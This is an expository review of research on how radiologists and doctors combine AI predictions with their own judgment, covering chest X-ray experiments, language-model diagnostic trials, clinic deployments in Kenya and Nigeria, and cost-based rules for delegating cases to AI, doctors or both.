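Weighted by their shares, the observed changes nearly cancel out, for a net loss of about 0.2 points. If the radiologists had combined the AI prediction with their own reading correctly, they would have gained almost 8 points, roughly a third of the original gap. That estimate depends on the statistical model, which the researchers trained on data from the same experiment but always tested on patients it had not been trained on.

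The two-weight formula predicts the direction of the changes better than their size. In the first group, it predicts an improvement of 1.8 points, about a fifth of the actual improvement.

### When the two errors cancel

The two errors often have opposite effects, because taking overlapping evidence at face value makes people revise too much, while giving it a low weight makes them revise too little. In the example with odds of 1:4 and an AI ratio of 10, suppose the AI's prediction is based mostly on things the radiologist has also seen, so that only a ratio of 2 is new.

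| Way of combining | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, no overlap | 10 × 1/4 | 71% |
| Estimated weights | 10^0.26 × (1/4)^0.88 | 35% |
| Correct, if only 2:1 is new | 2 × 1/4 | 33% |

The radiologist who makes both mistakes arrives at 35%, which is almost exactly the right answer. Correcting only the automation neglect, for instance by persuading the radiologist to trust the AI as much as themselves, would move that estimate toward 71% and make it less accurate.

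The errors cancel only when the overlap is about this large. If the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, all of the 10:1 may be new information, which would make 35% far too low. To weigh the AI's prediction correctly, a radiologist would have to judge the overlap for each patient without knowing which parts of the image led to the prediction.

### Is this the conservatism of the 1960s?

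The weight of 0.26 is close to the 0.32 that Phillips and Edwards found for their strongest chips. In both cases people moved toward the evidence but gave it much less than its full weight. In the radiology experiment, a simple formula would also have matched the specialists better than the radiologists did, with or without help. This supports Edwards's broader argument that people lose information when they combine evidence themselves.

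Chips drawn with replacement are conditionally independent, so a weight below 1 is always an error. But some discount is correct for an AI that looks at the same X-ray as the radiologist, because their evidence overlaps. In the last example, the right response to a face-value ratio of 10 was to treat it as 2, which corresponds to a weight of 0.30. A radiologist who handled the overlap perfectly would therefore look about as conservative as the real ones. The real radiologists' mistake was to discount the AI by a similar amount whether or not its prediction added new information.

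The chip subjects also knew how strong the evidence was, because the experimenter had told them what was in the bags. The radiologists had to estimate the AI's reliability from accuracy figures and 50 examples. Agarwal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the radiologists revised their opinions incorrectly or revised them correctly but misjudged the AI's reliability. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly, but believes that a prediction has a ratio of 1.8 when the true ratio is 10, will respond as if b were 0.26.

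Psychologists faced nearly the same question in the 1960s, when they tried to tell whether people misread the evidence or combined it badly. If radiologists misjudge how accurate the AI is, better training or more experience with it could help. If they know how accurate it is but combine its predictions badly with their own readings, Edwards's remedy of leaving that step to a computer makes more sense. In a survey after the experiment, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, which counts against simple distrust, but a person can think a tool is accurate and still underestimate how much a particular prediction should change their mind. Phillips asked his newspaper editors for the ratios directly, and asking radiologists something similar would help to separate the explanations.

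Some evidence on this comes from a simpler task. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 members of the public photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its predictions.) Participants then saw an AI's prediction of which age group was more likely and could revise their answers. About half had learned how accurate the AI was and how often it made each prediction for people in each age group. Participants with and without this information revised their answers in much the same way, so not knowing the AI's accuracy does not seem to explain how they revised.

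The pattern also raises doubts about the formula. People hardly changed their opinions when the AI confirmed what they already firmly believed, and changed them most when it contradicted a firm belief. A formula with fixed weights on log odds predicts relatively small changes in probability near 0% and 100% and larger ones in the middle. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules fitted their data better. In one, people who already agree with the AI keep their opinion, and people who disagree move part of the way to the nearest opinion that agrees with it.

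This does not refute the analysis of the radiologists, who saw a probability rather than only a recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a more flexible, curved version of their formula, which gave nearly the same boundary for recommending follow-up. But the meaning of the weights depends on the formula and on smaller choices in the analysis. When the researchers first adjusted each radiologist's unaided probabilities to match how often the specialists found the condition, the estimates became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. The face-value version still fitted best, so signal dependence neglect remained, but most of the automation neglect disappeared. The radiologists now seemed to underweight the AI and themselves about equally. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would report 62%, and the two errors would no longer cancel. The evidence for signal dependence neglect is therefore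 stronger than the evidence that radiologists particularly undervalue the machine.

### The specialists' opinion as the standard

All these results measure agreement with five specialists, who can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tried several alternative standards, and the AI's ranking depended heavily on which one they used. When the standard was the consensus of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists, instead of 78%. When the researchers kept the specialists as the standard but left out patients for whom the specialists' average estimate was too close to 50% to give a clear answer, the AI beat 61%.

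A consensus of participants probably favors the participants, because they may share habits and blind spots. Even so, the claim that the AI was better than most radiologists is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

The average effect of AI help changed less and stayed small. For radiologists without the clinical history, it ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a worsening of 1.9 points. The improvement appeared when the standard was the specialists' average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and the worsening when it was the consensus of participants who had seen only the X-ray. The harm from intermediate predictions also appeared under the alternative standards.

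The benefit of the clinical history depends more on the choice of standard. It disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. This is partly to be expected, since a standard set without the notes cannot reflect the information in them. But some of the 4% gain may have arisen because radiologists and specialists drew the same conclusions from the same notes, whether or not those conclusions were right.

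A small study shows how much the apparent value of an AI can depend on the labels used to measure accuracy. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when they were scored against labels from the public database that had also supplied its training data. A panel of one qualified radiologist and two radiology trainees then regraded the images and found 23 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, judged by the panel's grades, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

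If an AI has learned the mistakes in a set of labels, a person who copies those mistakes will score well against the same labels. The chest experiment was less exposed to this problem because the specialists judged the patients afresh. But a new panel doesn't guarantee a better standard. The knee panel's three members often disagreed before they discussed the images, so Baltay and colleagues present the panel's grades as a competing standard rather than a proven improvement.

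### From the experiment to the hospital

The radiologists in the experiment knew that the cases were old and that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment. They also answered with sliders instead of writing a normal report. Carelessness is still an unlikely explanation for the results, because the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

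Lack of experience with the AI is a more serious concern. About 60% of the participants had used some AI tool before, but none had worked with this one for months and learned which of its predictions were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans at a US hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then leveled off.

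The weight that radiologists give to an AI can therefore change over time, and an estimate from a short experiment may not apply to people who have used a tool for years. It is unclear whether the change was an improvement, because the radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy, so they could not tell which had happened. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, but they depend on many things besides how a scan is read.

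Results from other kinds of scan are mixed. *Digital breast tomosynthesis* builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast from many X-rays. The review *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant improvement when junior or senior radiologists had AI help. But in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), expert radiologists did better with a model's support, most clearly on medium-sized tumors. The chest experiment, which found an average effect of zero, tested only one AI on one task. An AI that detects what radiologists tend to miss would overlap less with their own reading.

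### Differences between radiologists

The AI made a difference to some radiologists even though the average effect was zero. In the chest experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with its help. The estimated weights also varied from person to person, so b = 0.26 describes the group better than it describes any one radiologist.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for predictors of who benefits among 140 of the participants, using 15 findings instead of two. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect of AI assistance ranged from a worsening of 8.9 points to an improvement of 5.6. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who gained. Neither did skill without the AI, although less skilled radiologists might seem to have more to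 gain.

Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill without AI and their improvement with it on separate patients, and found no statistically significant relationship between the two. Using the same patients for both measurements would make the least skilled radiologists appear to benefit most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some patients without AI will probably do better on them the next time, with or without help. The size of the AI's errors mattered more, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

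Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analyzed all 227 radiologists on the same 15 findings and added a measure of self-knowledge, defined as how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists with better self-knowledge gained more from the AI than others of similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar self-knowledge. Both relationships were modest. A typical difference in self-knowledge (one standard deviation) went with an extra improvement of about half a percentage point, and the relationship with self-knowledge was not statistically significant in some of the smaller groups Martin examined separately.

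Overall accuracy in this analysis rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. This result is slightly more favorable than the main result of Agarwal and colleagues, but this measure of accuracy treats probabilities of 51% and 99% as the same answer. Most of the 15 findings are also rare, so the score depends mainly on recognizing when they are absent. In the main analysis, too, the AI helped most when it indicated that nothing was there.

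## Do doctors diagnose better with a language model?

CheXpert gave the radiologists only a probability for each condition. A language model can also list the findings behind its diagnosis, answer questions and respond to objections, which might help doctors work out how much of its evidence is new to them. Several randomized trials have tested whether doctors diagnose better when they can consult such a model.

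### The GPT-4 trial

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

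For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know which group an answer came from.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the same cases, its median score was 92%.

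Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, says in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* that adding a physician "actually reduced diagnostic accuracy", but the trial doesn't quite show this. The researchers gave GPT-4 each full case with a prompt they had refined in advance, while the doctors wrote their own questions. Many doctors may therefore never have seen an answer that would score 92%. That score also comes from only three runs through the six cases.

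Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might need training in prompting the model, or that hospitals could supply ready-made prompts. They also thought a model might help more if it pointed out findings that did not fit the doctor's list of possible diagnoses. The trial tested none of these ideas, and it did not show whether the doctors failed to get good answers from GPT-4 or got them and didn't accept them.

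### Giving the model the whole case

A model can't use a finding that nobody gives it. In the appendicitis example, the correct probability was 65%, after allowing for the overlap between guarding and rigidity. If the doctor forgets to type that the pain has moved, even a model that reasons perfectly will give a probability of 38%.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, avoided this problem by having 70 doctors paste each whole case into a version of GPT-4 with a prepared prompt. They used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial. The model suggested five diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then compare its list with the doctor's, show where the two agreed, and criticize each diagnosis. One group of doctors saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted in their answers with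 the case, and could then revise them.

Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second averaged 75% before consulting the model and 82% after. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with its help.

The trial had no group that worked entirely without AI, so part of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from doctors taking a second look at the case. Doctors who knew that help was coming might also have tried less hard at first, although their 75% is close to the 74% that doctors without GPT-4 scored in the earlier trial.

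GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the doctors' improvement to the prompt and the procedure rather than a better model. But the doctors also differed between the trials. The researchers report that 32% of participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in theirs.

### Who gives an opinion first?

The 3-point advantage for seeing the model's opinion first could easily be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. But doctors who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which account for only 4 of the 19 points in the scoring scheme. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive before a doctor has formed an opinion. That helps when the model is more accurate than the doctor, as it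 was in this trial, but is dangerous in the cases the model gets wrong.

The order in which the doctor and the model answered also affected the model's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the model went first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers, but this instruction did not always work.

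When a model copies the doctor, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent model names the doctor's leading diagnosis 80% of the time when that diagnosis is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the doctor's probability from 50% to 80%. If the model instead copies the doctor in half of all cases and judges the rest independently, it agrees 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 60% of the time when the doctor is wrong. The ratio falls to 1.5, and agreement should raise the probability only to 60%. A doctor who still moves to 80% is treating the model's opinion as independent, an error called signal dependence neglect.

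A program could keep the doctor and the model from influencing each other's answers by giving the model only the case and showing its answer only after the doctor has answered. The doctor would still have to decide whether to accept the model's answer.

### Good advice that doctors don't take

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 as a diagnostic aid on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists working in France. For each case, 53 of them gave an answer, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. The other 44 worked without AI. The right diagnosis was among the participant's top three in 57.5% of cases with the suggestion and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

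Poor prompting can't explain this gap, because the participants did not have to prompt the model. Participants were wrong at first in 178 cases where GPT-5's suggestion was right, and they corrected only 85 of these. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the participant saw an incorrect suggestion. They lost far more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, which looks like automation neglect.

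If doctors continue to accept only about half of the correct suggestions they need, better models will widen the gap between the number of mistakes doctors could correct and the number they do. For every ten additional mistakes a new model could help them correct, they would correct about five.

The suggestions may help less in practice, because the group without AI had no reference works to consult. The AI group's improvement, from 25.4% to 57.5%, is also a misleading measure of the benefit, since its first answers were less accurate than the other group's, perhaps because its members knew that a suggestion was coming.

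The way a model presents its advice may affect how well doctors use it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. A control group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

| What the radiologist saw | Improvement over no help | GPT-4's own accuracy in this format |
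|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for all five |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 12.2 points | 80% |

The list of five diagnoses did not make the radiologists more critical, even though it resembles the lists doctors draw up themselves. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other two formats.

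Step-by-step reasoning shows which findings a conclusion depends on, so a radiologist can notice when the model has misread the scan. But GPT-4 was also right more often in this format. The format's advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the answers were correct, but it was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from better answers rather than from the radiologists' ability to check them.

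There is less evidence on training. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. Measuring how much the course contributed to this gain would require a group that used the model without taking the course.

### When the model has little to add

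Advice can improve a doctor's diagnosis only if it adds something the doctor doesn't already know. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three cases of rare rheumatic disease. Half used Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, and the others used their ordinary resources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that doctors with the model were right 33.3% of the time and those without it 35.0%. The model alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so it was no more accurate than the doctors working without it.

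Both groups' accuracy improved by about 11 points over their first answers, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Without a control group, the trial would have seemed to show that the model improved accuracy. Doctors did save time with the model, averaging 94 seconds per case instead of 206. But they became even more overconfident, as their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%.

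Medical students gained much more from a language model in another rheumatology trial, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026). Among 68 students, those with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. They also did better than the model alone, so a person and a model together can sometimes outperform either one separately. Students with the model spent longer on each case, an average of 505 seconds compared with 287, and the extra time may have helped.

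| Trial | Participants | Measure | Without model | With model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 doctors | Reasoning score (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors | Reasoning score (average) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97, mostly kidney specialists | Right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| ALLIANCE | 82 doctors | Right top diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
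| Roemer and colleagues | 68 medical students | Right top diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% | Below 77.5% |

Pooled studies show that doctors diagnose slightly better on average with a language model. The first version of a meta-analysis by Feuerriegel and colleagues, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, covered 15 studies and 498 physicians and found that using a model improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. An update covering 42 studies published up to June 2026 puts the effect at 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). With an effect of this size, the average doctor with a model would outperform about 59% of doctors without one. On the scoring scheme that Goh and colleagues used, the gain would be 3 or 4 points. The effect varies widely between specialties and models, and most of the studies were preprints or took place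 in simulated settings.

### Someone has already examined the patient

In all of these trials, the doctors worked from findings that someone else had collected and selected. Goh and colleagues replaced the name of one rash with "purple, red, lacy rash" so that the name would not give away the diagnosis. The doctors still had to recognize what the description meant, but they didn't have to notice the rash on the patient.

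Written cases mainly test two of the tasks in Edwards's division, judging the findings and combining them. They don't test whether a doctor asks the right question or feels a rigid abdomen, though a program's accuracy can depend on such observations. The Salt Lake City program, for example, did worse with a trainee's observations than with a cardiologist's. The scores of models working alone therefore support having them combine findings more than having them make the whole diagnosis.

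Using real hospital records makes the test more realistic but does not remove this limitation. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a comparison based on records from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model found the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases from the information available when the patient arrived, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians. But both the model and the physicians were reading what someone else had written. Although MAI-DxO had to ask for its findings, they also came from a written case file.

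### Trials with real patients

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. An early version of Penda's AI tool gave advice only on request. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In the later version, AI Consult, GPT-4o automatically reviews the officer's notes at several points during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one requires the officer to read a warning before continuing.

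*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without this tool across 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. Much of the benefit seems to have come from collecting the evidence more carefully, as with the structured forms in the Leeds program's trials.

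Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a heart murmur in an infant and credited the tool with helping. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A model that reads notes can suggest listening to a child's heart, but a clinician has to hear the murmur.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of AI Consult that measured patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, who saw 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

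Most primary care patients recover whichever officer they see, so even a useful tool would prevent few failures. The researchers estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. The tool did make reviewers of the written record more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

A better record does not always mean a better diagnosis. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two Nigerian clinics examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, and the ratings come from the 491 in which the researchers had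 correctly randomized the order of the plans.

The health workers changed their diagnoses in 41% of cases and their prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infections didn't show a clear improvement either. Suppose a health worker records a fever and a headache but never checks for a stiff neck. The model can suggest a plan that fits the note, and a reviewer who sees only the note will approve it. But a physician who examines the patient and finds a stiff neck will suspect meningitis.

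This makes the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues reported less convincing, because their reviewers also worked from the notes. It also complicates the evidence about rejected advice. In the Kenyan randomized trial, experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%, so they appeared to be neglecting good advice. In Nigeria, the model's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the examining physician's as toward it. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were barely better than chance at choosing the helpful ones.

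None of these clinic studies had an AI-alone group, because someone has to examine the patient. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the model's advice depended on the examination by giving the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded. Its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

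## Which cases should go to the machine, the doctor or both?

Edwards divided the work between people and machines the same way in every case. A hospital can instead use selective delegation, in which a rule sends each case to the machine alone, the doctor alone or the doctor with the machine. This suits the results from radiology, where the AI's predictions improved doctors' readings of some X-rays and worsened their readings of others. The rule can sort cases by the AI's prediction, which costs almost nothing and is available before a doctor looks at the image.

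### Comparing the cost of each option

In their radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues set out a rule of this kind. For each AI prediction, it picks the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = expected harm from errors + cost of the doctor's time

In a hypothetical hospital, a missed finding does $1,000 of harm, a false alarm does $500 and a doctor's reading costs $10. Past cases show how often the hospital's doctors make each error, with and without the AI's help.

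Of 100 patients to whom a calibrated AI gives a 30% probability of the finding, 30 have it. Without a doctor, the least harmful choice is to follow up none of them, which means 30 misses, or $300 per patient. Doctors working alone miss 8 findings and raise 14 false alarms, which comes to $150 per patient, or $160 including their time. When they also see the prediction, they still miss 8 but raise 20 false alarms, for a total of $190 including their time. These patients should therefore go to a doctor who doesn't see the prediction.

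| AI's prediction | AI alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 | $40 | $30 | AI alone |
| 30% | $300 | $160 | $190 | Doctor alone |
| 70% | $150 | $180 | $120 | Doctor with AI |

At 2%, the AI's help improves the doctor's reading, but using the AI alone costs even less. The cheapest option also depends on how much harm errors cause. If a miss caused only $50 of harm and a false alarm $25, the AI alone would be cheapest in every row.

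If doctors combined the evidence correctly, the hospital would have no reason to hide the prediction from them. It would only have to decide whether the doctor's contribution was worth $10.

### Delegating chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues applied the rule to cloudy areas in the lungs, using the readings from their experiment. They set the cost of a reading at $10, about what they had paid per patient. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss. They did not know what a miss costs in dollars, so they repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

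When a miss costs less than $100, the AI alone should read almost every X-ray. When a miss is costly enough, radiologists should read about 51% of them, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should still read the rest alone, even when the cost of radiologists' time hardly matters, because it was more accurate than radiologists with AI help when it predicted a probability near zero. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray unaided, the most accurate version of this rule for assigning cases reduces the harm from errors and saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per X-ray.

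If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they would do more of the work, because far more X-rays would go to a radiologist with AI. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI alone would still handle 21% of the cases, because a radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases.

The savings are less certain than the accuracy gains because the analysis covers one finding at a time. A radiologist who has to check the same X-ray for other problems still has to open it, so leaving one finding to the AI saves much less than $10. Legal duties of oversight may also rule out letting the AI diagnose alone.

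The rule would also change which cases the radiologists see. In the experiment they read an ordinary mix, but under the rule they would get mostly cases where the AI was unsure. They might then expect disease more often or take more care, whereas the calculation assumes they would read these X-rays exactly as before.

### A test with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used a fact-checking task to test whether a delegation rule worked as predicted. In the first stage, 1,501 members of the public judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access, that each statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

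These participants were right 73.5% of the time, and always following GPT-4o would have made them right 73.3% of the time. Although the totals were similar, which approach did better depended on the probability GPT-4o gave. When it was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, better than the 50% expected from guessing. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow GPT-4o.

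The best rule was therefore to accept GPT-4o's answer outside that range and give people the remaining statements with GPT-4o's probabilities. In the second stage, the researchers tested this rule and several alternatives on new participants.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People judge every statement without AI | 68.9% |
| People judge every statement and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
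| People judge every statement and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI handles confident cases, people judge the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI handles confident cases, people judge the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability helped considerably when they judged every case. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest, showing them the probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the remaining predictions were close to 50%, so they gave people little information.

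When GPT-4o was confident, participants did worse than it did, more because they were overconfident than because they made less effort. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated certainly true than on those it rated 50%, but this made their own evidence only slightly less accurate.

The researchers also estimated weights for the two sources of evidence, as in the radiology study. Participants gave GPT-4o's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. If the odds start even, a person's own evidence favors "false" by 3:1, and the AI's independent evidence favors "true" by 4:1, then the correct odds are 4:3 in favor of "true", a probability of 57%. With the estimated weights, the probability falls to 34%, and the person wrongly overrides the AI.

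Perfect combination would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting the overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1. A weight of 1.6 is the opposite of the conservatism that Edwards described, but a machine that combined the evidence would correct either error.

In the radiology study, the main estimates suggested that radiologists undervalued the AI instead. Alex Moehring, who coauthored both studies, told Krass (2025) in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* that radiologists judge X-rays all day and so learn how far to trust their own reading. This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the studies may partly reflect the method, since most of the undervaluing disappeared when the researchers first calibrated the radiologists' probabilities.

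People can improve accuracy less when the AI is better. A 2026 revision of the fact-checking paper repeats the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. The best rule would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o. If people judged every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions based on the 2024 participants' behavior, not results of a new experiment.

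The AI in the chest X-ray study dates from 2019, so a current one might also leave radiologists with fewer cases where they can help. But doctors can gather evidence that a model can't, for example by feeling a patient's abdomen, whereas a model with web access can look up almost anything a fact-checker can.

### When the doctor and the AI know the same things

The best arrangement depends partly on how much the doctor's information overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of separate information with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from only one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, but independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. If treatment required a probability of 75%, it would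 take both flags to justify it.

If the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, its flag adds no information, and the probability that a flagged patient has the disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumes the two flags are independent will still believe it is 83.1%, and will treat many healthy people.

Amin and colleagues study the range between these extremes with a model in which the doctor and the AI each have some of the clues from a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The doctor in the model treats all the AI's clues as new.

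The task is to estimate a quantity, such as the severity of a disease, with as small an average squared error as possible. The strength of each source is its precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller. If p is the precision of what everyone knows in advance, d that of the doctor's information and a that of the AI's, the errors are:

doctor alone: 1 ÷ (p + d)

AI alone: 1 ÷ (p + a)

doctor with AI: 1 ÷ T + 2 × overlap × a ÷ T², where T = p + d + a

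The first part of the last formula is the error the doctor would make if no clues overlapped. The second part is the penalty for overlap, which combines the loss of new information with the harm from counting clues twice.

The table applies these formulas when p and d are equal. Its entries give the AI's precision as a multiple of the doctor's.

| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
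|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps the doctor. When it is somewhat larger, a weak AI does harm, and a better one helps only over a narrow range. When the overlap is 85%, the hospital should switch directly from the doctor to the AI as soon as the AI is better than the doctor.

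In every row, as the AI improves, it eventually has the lowest error on its own. This result depends on doctors continuing not to allow for the overlap. If they did, the AI's help would never increase their error, and the AI alone would never be more accurate than a doctor who had its help.

The model also assumes that doctors give the AI's evidence full weight. The radiologists seemed to give it much less, so the model probably overestimates the harm from overlap in their case. In the fact-checking study, people's judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's when true and false statements were analyzed separately, so overlap had little effect there.

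### Training AI on what doctors miss

Amin and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap by training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Moehring makes a similar proposal in the interview with Krass. If an AI reported only information that the doctor had not used, the doctor could correctly treat it as independent evidence.

In the appendicitis example, an ordinary AI that detected rigidity would give a likelihood ratio of 2.5. A doctor who had already counted the guarding would then reach a 79% probability of appendicitis. An AI trained to add to the doctor's findings would give a ratio of 1.25, which leads to the correct probability of 65%.

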